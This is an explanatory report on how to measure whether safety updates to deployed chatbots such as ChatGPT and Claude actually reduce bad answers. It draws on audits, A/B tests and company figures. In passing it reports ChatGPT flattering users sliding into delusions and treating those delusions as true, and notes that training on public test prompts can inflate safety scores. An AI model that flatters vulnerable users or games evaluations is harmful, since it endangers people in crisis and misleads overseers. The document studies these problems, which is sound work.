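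The third comparison, from a trial of chest pain units in British hospitals, counts as agreement only because overlapping intervals are a lenient test. The trial found that the units raised admissions by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to +5.8. The time series found a fall of 5.2 points, with an interval from −9.0 to −1.3. If the two estimates are independent, the gap of 6.7 points is about 2.3 standard errors, which most researchers would call a significant disagreement.

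The error may lie in the trial rather than the time series. Before the launch, admissions had been rising slightly in the hospitals that got a unit and falling slightly in the others, and the usual trial analysis ignores such trends. When Fretheim and colleagues tracked the difference between the two groups over time, they found a fall of 8.1 points. Randomisation balances groups only on average, so in a trial with few hospitals the groups' trends can still differ.

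The fourth series gave the wrong answer. In a trial led by Robbie Foy, English doctors received short educational messages on their diabetic patients' test reports. The share of tests showing good blood-sugar control had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. It stopped at the same time among doctors who got no messages, and Fretheim and colleagues could not find out why. Without that comparison group, an analyst would have credited the messages. This was also the longest series, with 24 data points before the messages began and 35 after.

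### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful series had steady baselines. Chatbot traffic may be less steady, like that of Oregon's emergency departments, since Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between models. A company can check its own record for breaks before the release, as Baicker and Svoronos did.

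A sharp start and a large effect also helped. The American alert began to work the day it was switched on, and its effect is easy to see on a graph. In Oregon, the true effect averaged about 0.0025 visits per person per fortnight, while the sign-up drive added about 0.005 when it began, a disturbance twice as large as the effect itself.

A safety evaluation can easily select users at a moment of crisis by accident. To test whether an update helped vulnerable users, a company might identify them by what they wrote in the weeks before the release. Many of them would have recovered under the old model. Sampling from everyone who used the product avoids this problem but leaves fewer crisis conversations to study. Even with that sample, if the company rushes out an update after a week of bad answers, the data will show a similar spike in problems before the release.

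None of these precautions explains the result of the diabetes trial, where people did not choose when to join and the series was long. Baicker and Svoronos suggest that a change in one or a few clinics is safer to study than a population-wide policy, because researchers are more likely to notice what else happened. But the diabetes messages were a local change, and something else still happened. Fretheim and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to predict when a series needs a control group.

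The list of conditions is a hypothesis. Researchers drew it up after seeing a handful of results, and nobody has used it to predict which new trial results a time series would reproduce.

### Redesigned search warnings

A closer parallel to a safety update comes from Ahmia, a search engine for the Tor network, which hides its users' identities. When someone enters a term associated with child sexual abuse material, Ahmia blocks the search and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM Intervention* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) examines a redesign of these warnings that began on 1 September 2025.

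The site introduced nine messages, one neutral and eight meant to persuade. On most days everyone saw the same message, and the site rotated through the nine in a fixed order. On every tenth day it showed them at random. Over 70 days, each message ran alone on seven days, one for each day of the week, and the other seven days were randomised.

This makes it possible to check a comparison between days against a randomised one, and the two agree well. On the randomised days, the most effective message, which stressed the harm to children, had an odds ratio of 1.76 relative to the neutral one. That corresponds to about 19.6% of people clicking for help, compared with 12.2% after the neutral message. On the single-message days, its odds ratio was 1.60. The smallest odds ratio for any persuasive message was 1.12 on the randomised days and 1.11 on the single-message days.

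The estimates from randomised days are much more precise. For the harm message, the interval runs from 1.66 to 1.86 on randomised days and from 1.34 to 1.90 on single-message days. The second interval is about three times as wide on a logarithmic scale, even though each message had about nine times as much traffic on its own days as on randomised days. Differences between days add uncertainty to the single-message comparison, whereas on a randomised day all nine messages are shown to the same pool of visitors amid the same news.

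The rotation is also a much easier case than a single release date. Each message ran seven times, so an unusual week would have affected most of them. A company that switches everyone to a new model once has no later period with the old model to compare.

No randomised benchmark exists for the launch itself, because the site never showed the old and new pages during the same period. The share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.73% in the 70 days before the launch to 15.67% in the 70 days after. A time-series analysis estimated an immediate jump with an odds ratio of 2.01. This estimate can't be compared with the 1.76, which compares two new messages.

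The launch also changed the page. The old warning was a stack of several panels, including a survey invitation, and the new one put the self-help programme first in a single prominent panel. On the randomised days, the neutral message got clicks 12.17% of the time, so about half of the rise at launch appeared without any persuasive wording. Ó Ciardha and colleagues tentatively attribute that half to the new layout, but the estimate comes from a before-and-after comparison and could include the effects of anything else that changed around 1 September.

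### Opting in to a Windows feature

Young and Dillon's Windows study uses a randomised sample as a benchmark for an opt-in sample, each with more than 400,000 devices. In the first two weeks of December 2022, the feature was on for 2.6% of devices in the randomised sample and 4.5% in the opt-in sample.

The feature affected two measures of performance, which Microsoft has not identified publicly. For the measure it targeted, the share of devices with the outcome started at about 99%. The feature lowered that share by 43 percentage points, to roughly 56%, whereas the opt-in data suggested a fall of 54 points, to 45%.

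The other measure was a general one that the feature raised slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. Before any adjustment, the difference between devices with and without the feature was 1.21 units in the opt-in data and 0.43 in the experiment. Young and Dillon then did three things:

1. They dropped the devices that were very unlikely to have opted in, which removed about a third of the sample.
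2. They used machine learning to predict each device's outcome and its chance of opting in, and tuned the models on held-out data.
3. They averaged the predictions of many models.

After this, all five estimation methods tested gave confidence intervals that included the true effect. Badly tuned models did no better than the raw difference.

The same data and methods that worked for one outcome failed for the other, probably because the recorded characteristics were only weakly related to the targeted measure. Among devices with the feature, these characteristics predicted the measure barely better than chance. A company that adjusts for country, account age and subscription could easily have the same problem when measuring crisis conversations.

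Sensitivity analysis, a standard diagnostic, would not have revealed that the biased estimate was 11 points too big. It measures how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to reduce an estimate to zero. That influence would have had to explain only 1.3% of the remaining variation in both opting in and the outcome for the accurate estimate, but about 75% for the biased one. Young and Dillon point out that the test was right about what it measures, since the targeted effect was real and very large.

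Both Windows samples cover the same two weeks, so the season, the news and any other updates affected them alike. The study therefore tests selection into adoption but doesn't test whether a comparison across time would have worked. Its findings apply where users choose when to get a safety update, for instance by installing a new version of an app. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) has the same limit. It describes four within-study comparisons at Twitter, each of which compared an A/B test with an observational study of something users could control, such as personalised advertising.

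### How far the benchmarks carry over to model updates

None of these comparisons tests a safety update to a language model. The ones that test a change over time come from health care, while the Windows and Twitter studies compare users over the same period. Ahmia's rotation comes closest on both counts, but it compares warnings, and its launch had no control group.

In some ways, effects are easier to estimate from time series in the health trials than they would be for a model release. The people running a trial usually try to change one thing, on a date they set in advance. A company may release an update in response to a bad week, announce it publicly and add a hotline banner the same morning. Baicker and Svoronos also consider population-wide changes harder to study, and a worldwide release would be one.

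In other ways, a model release is easier to evaluate. A chatbot produces hourly data, and a new model changes its answers the moment it goes live. The error in Oregon came mostly from projecting a line over 19 months. The estimated jump at the launch was close to zero, unsurprisingly, since winners enrolled gradually over half a year. Oregon is strong evidence against a long projection from an unstable baseline, but much weaker evidence against comparing the few days on either side of a release.

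A company could settle much of this with any past A/B test for which it has data on the treated users from before the test began. It would set aside the control group, run its usual before-and-after analysis on the treated users, and compare the estimate with the A/B test's result. The two can differ widely. The planning step in Google's design agent raised server errors, but a before-and-after chart would have made it appear to cut them sharply.

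One such error is too few to estimate a margin, but twenty would be enough for a usable one. Suppose that, over 20 past updates, the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If the errors are roughly normal, the 95% margin for the next update is about ±0.9 points. An apparent fall of 0.5 points in the rate of bad answers could then easily occur even if the update had no effect.

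The margin would probably still be too narrow for an emergency release. Companies can A/B test updates that can wait, and those updates are less likely to follow a bad week. A test on a small share of users also attracts no publicity, so its treated group doesn't include the curious visitors who arrive after an announcement.

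## Audits that show what changed in the model and when

An analyst can use an error margin from past A/B tests only if they know when the model changed and what changed in it. Companies announce some changes late and never announce others. Outsiders can look for when and how a deployed model changed by sending it the same prompts every day and watching for a step, a day on which the answers change and stay changed. Unlike replay, which compares two models the tester already has, a repeated audit monitors a service whose operator may replace the model without telling anyone.

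### Holding everything else constant

The auditor keeps the prompts, the settings and the grader identical, including the order of any list in the prompts, so that a sudden change in the results must come from the service or from the auditor's own software. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Oleg Vasilyev asked each chatbot to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day. Two runs on the same day typically differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list every night.

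A setting that stays constant throughout an audit can still hide a change in the model. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Sarah Cen and colleagues cut every answer off after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) to save money. Models with web search often used up those tokens restating the question, so their answers looked alike from day to day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search showed none of the step changes that appeared without search.

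Auditors also benefit from including a model that cannot change, such as an open-weight one running on their own computer, because any shift in its answers comes from a fault in the audit.

### A paired comparison of 1,000 prompts

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 prompts the day before a release and again the day after. Ninety answers turn from unsafe to safe, 40 turn from safe to unsafe, and 870 keep their grade. The gain is:

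(90 − 40) / 1,000 = 5 percentage points

Its standard error is:

√(90 + 40 − 50²/1,000) / 1,000 = √127.5 / 1,000 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. Pairing helps because each prompt serves as its own control. If the old model gave 200 unsafe answers and the new one 150, testing the models on two separate sets of 1,000 prompts would give a standard error of 1.7 points. The auditor would need about 2,250 prompts per model to match the precision of the paired test.

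McNemar's test, which uses only the 130 answers that changed, gives the same result. If the update did nothing, each of these answers would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The expected count would be 65 each way, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the observed 90 is more than four standard deviations too high.

Some of the 130 changes may be due to chance rather than the update. Running the old model twice might flip 30 answers each way. Such flips cancel out on average but add noise. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. A thousand prompts made by rewording 50 questions contain much less information than a thousand different questions.

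An auditor who tests every day for 100 days at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms. She can use a stricter threshold, or require the change to persist for several days. Days with no detected change can also serve as placebo dates.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Each conversation began with one of 14 fixed messages, including one from a sleepless person who thinks the lifts in the building obey their thoughts. Graders scored the replies for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

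The researchers ran these conversations in early October 2025 through OpenAI's API, which software developers use to send prompts to a model. They compared the results with a mid-August run that used the same 14 opening messages. The same dated version of GPT-5 graded both sets. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but clearly more good than bad in October. GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

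GPT-4o's stability makes it unlikely that the grader or the simulated user caused the reversal. OpenAI probably replaced the GPT-5 model during the study. Kirgis and colleagues queried gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using, so OpenAI can replace the model without changing the name.

However, they could not say what OpenAI had changed, or on which day. With only two dates, they could not distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, or one update from several. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company deployed an update for users in distress on 3 October. That update is an obvious candidate, but "early October" could mean before or after it, and the paper does not attribute the reversal to any particular update.

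Only the opening messages were fixed, because the simulated user reacted to each reply. If the August model agreed with a strange idea in its second reply, the user would go further in the third message, and the conversation could keep getting worse. This is more realistic than a single prompt, but a small change in the model could produce a large change in the score. The effective sample is also closer to 14 conversations than to 280 replies.

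### The app and the API

Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants hold the October conversations in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window, copying messages back and forth by hand. The scores below are averages from two human graders, weighted by how strong each behaviour was, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Bad behaviour | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
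| GPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

In API tests, the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reduced bad behaviour by 85% and multiplied good behaviour by 17. In the chat window, bad behaviour fell by 69%, and the rise in good behaviour, about a third, was within the margin of error. An API audit would have got the direction right but greatly overstated the improvement for people using the app.

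OpenAI describes the models behind the two channels as the same or nearly the same. But an app can add its own system prompt, tools and safety filters, and it can send some messages to a different model. If ChatGPT switched models this way during these tests, some of the "GPT-4o" replies in the chat window came from GPT-5. Even the chat tests didn't cover ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, because the researchers used temporary chats, which switch it off.

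### Steps that nobody announced

Audits of this kind became well known in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences. Their work is now mainly of historical interest. The models are obsolete, and OpenAI had labelled the versions as different, so the comparison could not show whether a model changes while its label stays the same.

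*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) for changes in the models. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible first words of its reply. They compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24 and flagged only shifts far outside the endpoint's usual variation. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. A year of hourly checks on one endpoint would cost about 14 cents.

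The audit found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a comparison with 28 days on each side of a release has about a 12% chance of containing an unannounced one. That figure may not apply to the big consumer chatbots, since 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, mostly hosted by smaller firms. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, but one of them was a dated version of GPT-4o, which is very different from an alias that is updated to match the model in the app.

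The method can show when a model changed but not why. New hardware and new training can both shift the probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to tell them apart. A shift in the response to "x" also doesn't show whether the model has become safer. Auditors can sensibly use the method as a cheap way to decide when to run the full set of safety prompts.

#### The steps of September 2024

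Cen and colleagues asked their election questions almost daily from July to November 2024. They found a step in GPT-4o's answers in early October, which matched a known update, and steps around 3 and 24 September that they could not explain. The September steps were small changes of wording that persisted across many questions. Before 3 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to respond that it was "not possible" to predict vote shares. Afterwards it tended to apologise and respond that it could not.

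Several Claude and GPT models changed together on 3 September. It would be odd for two rival companies to update their models on the same day, and the researchers were using dated versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which should not change. A fault or edit in the audit's own software seems at least as likely. The researchers did change which model they queried at Perplexity, an AI search company, that same day. But Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no sudden change, and a change in shared software would probably have affected it too. Running an open-weight model on the researchers' own machine might have shown which explanation was right.

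#### Changes that come and go

Some changes last only days. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave Vasilyev August 2026 instead of January as the end date of its training data. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated proposed reforms as less controversial. Both the date and the answers reverted for one day in the middle of this period. Models are unreliable about their own details, but the fact that these changes coincided suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. An audit on two dates could have sampled either version.

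Claude Opus 5's spell of unusually neutral answers ended on 22 September, the day Opus 5.5 came out, which shows how such an episode can look like the effect of a release. At one of the two settings Vasilyev tested, the average size of Opus 5's scores, ignoring their sign, rose from about 2.4 in the nine days before that date to 2.8 afterwards. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 hadn't changed since July, and Vasilyev could not find the cause of the rise.

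### Changes that collide with a release

Even with a confirmed step on the right day, several changes may have arrived together. OpenAI later reported large reductions in bad answers for its October 2025 safety update, but that update overlapped with a new routing system. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying in late September that the company had started testing the system. ChatGPT could pass messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, and then switch back. The Decoder reported that users were not told of a switch unless they asked which model was active, and that OpenAI had earlier described the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category.

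According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began rolling out a retrained GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, on 3 October. It also redirected sensitive messages from reasoning models to the new Instant.

In an invented example, the router sent 40% of sensitive messages to a reasoning model before the update, and that model answered 1% of them badly. The old Instant answered the other 60% and got 5% wrong, so the overall rate was 3.4%. After the update, the new Instant answers every sensitive message and gets 1% wrong. The rate in live traffic falls by 2.4 percentage points, but a fixed-prompt audit of Instant alone would show a fall of 4 points. Both figures are correct, because the audit measures only the retraining, while the live figure measures the retraining and the new routing together, against a baseline in which the reasoning model already handled 40% of the messages.

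#### Infrastructure faults

The model can also behave differently because something breaks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
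- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- Code deployed at about the same time triggered a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the likeliest next word.

Anthropic deployed its fixes at different times between 2 and 16 September, and one platform still had to be fixed after that. A safety update released in those weeks would have had a badly contaminated baseline or a contaminated follow-up period.

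A fixed-prompt audit could easily have missed this. With 1,000 prompts a day, a 0.8% fault affects about eight. If half of those answers turned unsafe, the rate would rise by 0.4 points, well within the noise of the paired example above. In the worst hour the rise would have been 8 points, but only an audit run in that hour would have detected it. An audit run through Amazon's cloud service would have been even less likely to detect the routing fault, which never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

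#### Claude Code in spring 2026

A later case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three product changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction telling the model to be brief, and released Opus 4.7 the same day. The API was unaffected, so an API audit would have found nothing wrong.

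Comparing Claude Code just before and just after 16 April would have mixed the effects of the new model with those of the new brevity instruction. Anthropic separated them by testing Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with individual lines of the system prompt removed. In one evaluation, the brevity instruction lowered both models' scores by 3%, and the company withdrew it on 20 April. An outsider who can set the system prompt through the API can run the same test if the company has published the prompt.

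Users' own records can reveal changes that an API audit can't. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, in which Claude shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account fits her findings fairly well but does not confirm all of them. The sessions came from real use of the product, but the tasks were not fixed, so a change in the work people were doing could have contributed to the shift.

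### What release notes disclose

Release notes often date and describe a big launch well enough, but they can be late for smaller changes. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons at two settings, and accidentally reduced it at a third, "Extended". OpenAI's notes explain this under 4 February, when the company corrected the mistake. For 25 days, the model reasoned less than intended at that setting.

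The public record of a fault can lag even further behind. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the infrastructure faults, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, 38 days after the first fault began.

The descriptions also give little detail. In February 2026, OpenAI said an update to GPT-5.2 Instant made answers "more measured and grounded in tone". Such a change could easily affect how the model answers someone in distress, but the entry gives no safety results. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways a deployed model can change, including fine-tuning, compression, copying into a smaller model, new system prompts and further reinforcement learning, and a note about tone could refer to several of these.

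Even so, the notes help identify simultaneous changes. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant and removed canvas, a writing and coding workspace, from the same model. On 11 March, it retired GPT-5.1 and moved existing conversations to newer models, so those users changed model on a day when OpenAI released nothing. OpenAI lists product features on a separate page, *ChatGPT release notes*, which has entries for both 29 and 30 October 2026. An analyst needs to check both pages for the whole window, and finding no entry is weak evidence that nothing changed.

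### From the model's answers to its users

Fixed prompts protect an audit from composition shift, but they make the result depend on the auditor's mix of prompts. Suppose the 5-point gain in the paired example is the average of a 9-point gain on 500 prompts about suicide and a 1-point gain on 500 about conspiracy theories. If only one in ten of the relevant live conversations is about suicide, the expected gain in live traffic is 1.8 points, even if real users phrase their prompts exactly as the auditor did.

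Like replay, an audit leaves out what users do in response to the new answers. A set of prompts can also become less useful once it is public, because a company may train on it, deliberately or not, and the score can then improve more than the model does. Keeping some of the prompts private partly protects against this.

An audit can rule out explanations for a change in live traffic. If the rate of bad answers drops on Tuesday but the model's answers to fixed prompts don't change until Thursday, the new model did not cause Tuesday's drop. If both change on Thursday, the new model is a much more likely cause, though not the only possible one. For a consumer chatbot, the auditor should run at least some of the prompts in the app itself, because an API audit could miss the day the company changed the router or the app's system prompt.

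## Before-and-after figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside audits can show that a model changed, but usually only the company that runs it can count bad answers in live traffic. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the rate of bad answers from the version of GPT-5 Instant released on 3 October. It counted an answer as bad if it did not fully comply with the company's guidelines for the type of conversation. Compared with the 15 August version, the rate fell by 65% in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, by 65% for self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, where a user seems attached to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships.

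The announcement also included results from an automated test and a review by clinicians.

| Topic | Live traffic: fall in bad answers since August version | Automated test: compliant answers, August → October version | Automated test: fall in failures | Clinicians: fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
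| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

### Why the results differ

The live-traffic figures cover users' actual questions and the answers they got with ChatGPT's other safeguards switched on. For the automated test, OpenAI scored both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic, so the result depends on which conversations it chose. The clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced as the default model in August. Their figures therefore include any improvement GPT-5 had made over GPT-4o before the October update.

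#### Tests built from past failures

OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes improvement easier to measure but can exaggerate its size. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of real prompts, but on different prompts. The second model would pass every case in a test made only of the first model's failures, although users would be no safer with it.

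The size of the reduction also depends on the test used, even within a single topic. In the technical addendum to its announcement, OpenAI reported two other self-harm tests. Failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on prompts about self-harm intent and from 19.5% to 11.0% on requests for instructions. These are reductions of 47% and 44%, compared with 61% in the table above.

Later data from OpenAI show how much results from such tests can differ from those in live traffic. Williams and colleagues published self-harm figures from both for four of the company's reasoning models.

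| Model | Failures on difficult self-harm prompts | Bad self-harm answers per 100,000 live replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, test failures fell by about three quarters and the live rate by about a third. The live rate also depends on how often users bring up self-harm, so the two need not change together. The tests were also not very good at predicting the direction of change. Across nine kinds of disallowed content, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models 13 times, and the tests predicted the direction only seven times. In three of the six misses, the tests showed no change because both models had perfect scores on the extremism test. Given this record, the 89% fall in test failures is reasonable evidence that the October version was safer, but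 weak evidence of how much safer it was for users.

#### The clinicians' baseline

The clinicians' 39% does not confirm the 65% from live traffic either. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave non-ideal answers in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. If this also held for the conversations the clinicians reviewed, then for every 100 bad answers from GPT-4o, the August version of GPT-5 would have given at most 75 and the October version 61. The October update would then have cut bad answers by at most 19%. This is a rough check because the 25% and 39% figures probably come from different conversations, but it shows how much the measured improvement depends on the baseline.

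The figures from the clinicians' ratings are also imprecise. The clinicians rated 677 answers on severe mental health symptoms. If each model gave half of those answers and half of GPT-4o's were bad, the 95% interval around the 39% reduction would run from about 26% to 50%.

Clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of answers. If the disagreements were random mistakes, they would make the two models look more alike than they are. At 74% agreement, each clinician would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a measured fall from 50% bad answers to 30.5% would correspond to a true fall from 50% to about 22%, a reduction of 56%. This correction would not apply if the clinicians had different opinions about what a good answer is.

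### Other changes between August and October

OpenAI credits the model update itself with the improvements in mental health and emotional reliance. It attributes the 65% figure for self-harm to the improved model and "additional safeguards", and that figure covers answers from its "models" (plural). The figure therefore applies to the whole product, including the router OpenAI had begun testing in late September.

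The hotline access and break reminders announced alongside the update could also have lowered the rate of bad answers. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, so if the reminders led people to stop earlier, they would have prevented some bad answers.

But some of these changes were made before October. By 26 August, ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks during very long sessions and referring suicidal users to hotlines in the United States and Britain. The break reminders could have contributed to the measured fall only if OpenAI's baseline conversations came from before the reminders were introduced. OpenAI did not publish the dates it sampled, the number of conversations or a margin of error. It also did not say whether it graded the August conversations by the new guidelines.

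#### Could different users explain the fall?

New users alone could not have produced a 65% fall in the rate of bad answers. ChatGPT grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) to more than a billion by September (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). If new users added 10% to the relevant conversations and never got a bad answer, the overall rate of bad answers would drop by only 9%.

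A change in what existing users ask could matter more. In late August, OpenAI was responding publicly to reports of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. This news may have led some people to test how ChatGPT responded to suicidal messages, and others to stop confiding in it.

The invented traffic from the first worked example gives a sense of scale. There, 5% of sensitive conversations were hard, and the old model answered 20% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones badly. If every hard conversation disappeared, the overall rate would fall by 31% without any update. A fall of 65% would therefore require a real improvement. But the size of that improvement is uncertain:

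- If the hard share fell from 5% to 3%, an update that cut both rates by 60% would appear to have cut them by 65%.
- If the hard share rose to 17%, an update would have to cut both rates by 80% to produce the same apparent fall.

The real differences between hard and easy conversations are unknown and could be much larger. Still, composition shift is unlikely to explain the whole fall, especially since the automated tests used the same conversations for both versions and also showed large improvements. Results from the fixed-prompt runs by Kirgis and colleagues moved in the same direction between August and October.

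A control outcome could reveal hidden changes in OpenAI's measurements. Failures on sexual exploitation prompts would be a poor control, because retraining cut them from 21.5% to 9.0% in testing. Failures on threatening hate speech prompts would be a better one, since they fell only from 22.0% to 20.9%. If the live rate of bad answers to hateful prompts also halved in October, a change in grading or routing would be a likely reason.

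### Finding one message in 10,000

Before grading an answer, OpenAI has to find the relevant conversations, and they are rare. It estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that a classifier flags 90% of these messages (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9% of all others (its specificity). In a million messages:

- 100 show such signs, and the classifier flags 90 of them;
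- 999,900 do not, and the classifier flags about 1,000 of them by mistake.

Of the 1,090 flags, 90 are correct, or about 8%. With the same classifier, a larger share of flags would be correct on the other two topics, because they are more common. OpenAI has not published its own classifier's error rates, so the last column below is hypothetical.

| Topic | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Correct flags with this classifier |
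|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 8% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 31% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 21% |

OpenAI says it accepts some false positives because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change the published numbers considerably.

False flags can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the old model answers 30% of the genuine cases badly and 2% of the mistaken ones, and the update halves the first rate without affecting the second. The rate of bad answers among all flagged messages falls from 4.3% to 3.1%, a reduction of 29%, although people who are really in crisis get 50% fewer bad answers.

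A change in the classifier can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If the number of false flags doubled to 2,000 while the model stayed the same, the measured rate would fall from 4.3% to 3.2%, a drop of about a quarter. OpenAI was refining its definitions of these topics as part of the same work, and it cautions that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Running the same classifier on data from both periods would avoid this problem.

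A second, more careful check of the flagged messages would remove most of the false flags. If it kept 90% of the genuine cases and rejected 99% of the false ones, 81 genuine and 10 false flags would remain, so 89% would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, but both might wrongly flag a realistic short story about a psychotic character.

### A/B tests of later models

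OpenAI ran A/B tests of its next update on live users before the full release, and the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported early results. Compared with the October version, GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better on mental health, worse on emotional reliance and about the same on self-harm, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in these results. It had high confidence in only one comparison, in which the separate Thinking model improved on emotional reliance.

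OpenAI said the error bars were wide because bad answers are rare and the tests were small. If 5 in every 100,000 replies were bad, which is close to the rate for self-harm in live use of its reasoning models, each arm would need about 940,000 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 7 million replies in each arm.

The A/B tests and the offline tests sometimes disagreed. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests but slightly better with live users. The disagreement over self-harm was larger in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) reported that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in offline tests, one of which used simulated users who reacted to each reply. According to figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), 2.4% of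 GPT-5.2 Instant's replies in that test broke the self-harm policy, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 8.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant.

For both newer models, OpenAI also checked experiments on live users and observed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, but it gave no numbers. At a rate of 5 undesirable answers per 100,000 replies, a group of a million replies should contain about 50. An experiment with two groups of that size would almost certainly detect a tripling of the rate but could easily miss a rise of a third.

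The two results may be consistent. The offline tests used GPT-5.5 Instant without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, which may catch some of the additional bad answers in live use. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult. The live result is better evidence about the average user. The offline result suggests a possible problem in long, difficult conversations, which a small A/B test would rarely include.

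### Figures from 2026 that rest on replays

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described an update for risks that emerge gradually. OpenAI had trained the model to reinterpret an innocent-looking request in light of earlier messages. ChatGPT could also use short "safety summaries", temporary notes about serious warning signs in a user's previous conversations.

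OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in long conversations about harm to others. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. All four figures come from test conversations that OpenAI designed to resemble high-risk situations, so they belong with the replays and cannot be compared with the live-traffic figures from October.

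They are also hard to interpret without the starting scores. If "50%" is a relative increase, safe responses might have risen from 40% to 60%, cutting failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, cutting failures by three quarters. The October announcement was easier to interpret because it gave the scores of both versions.

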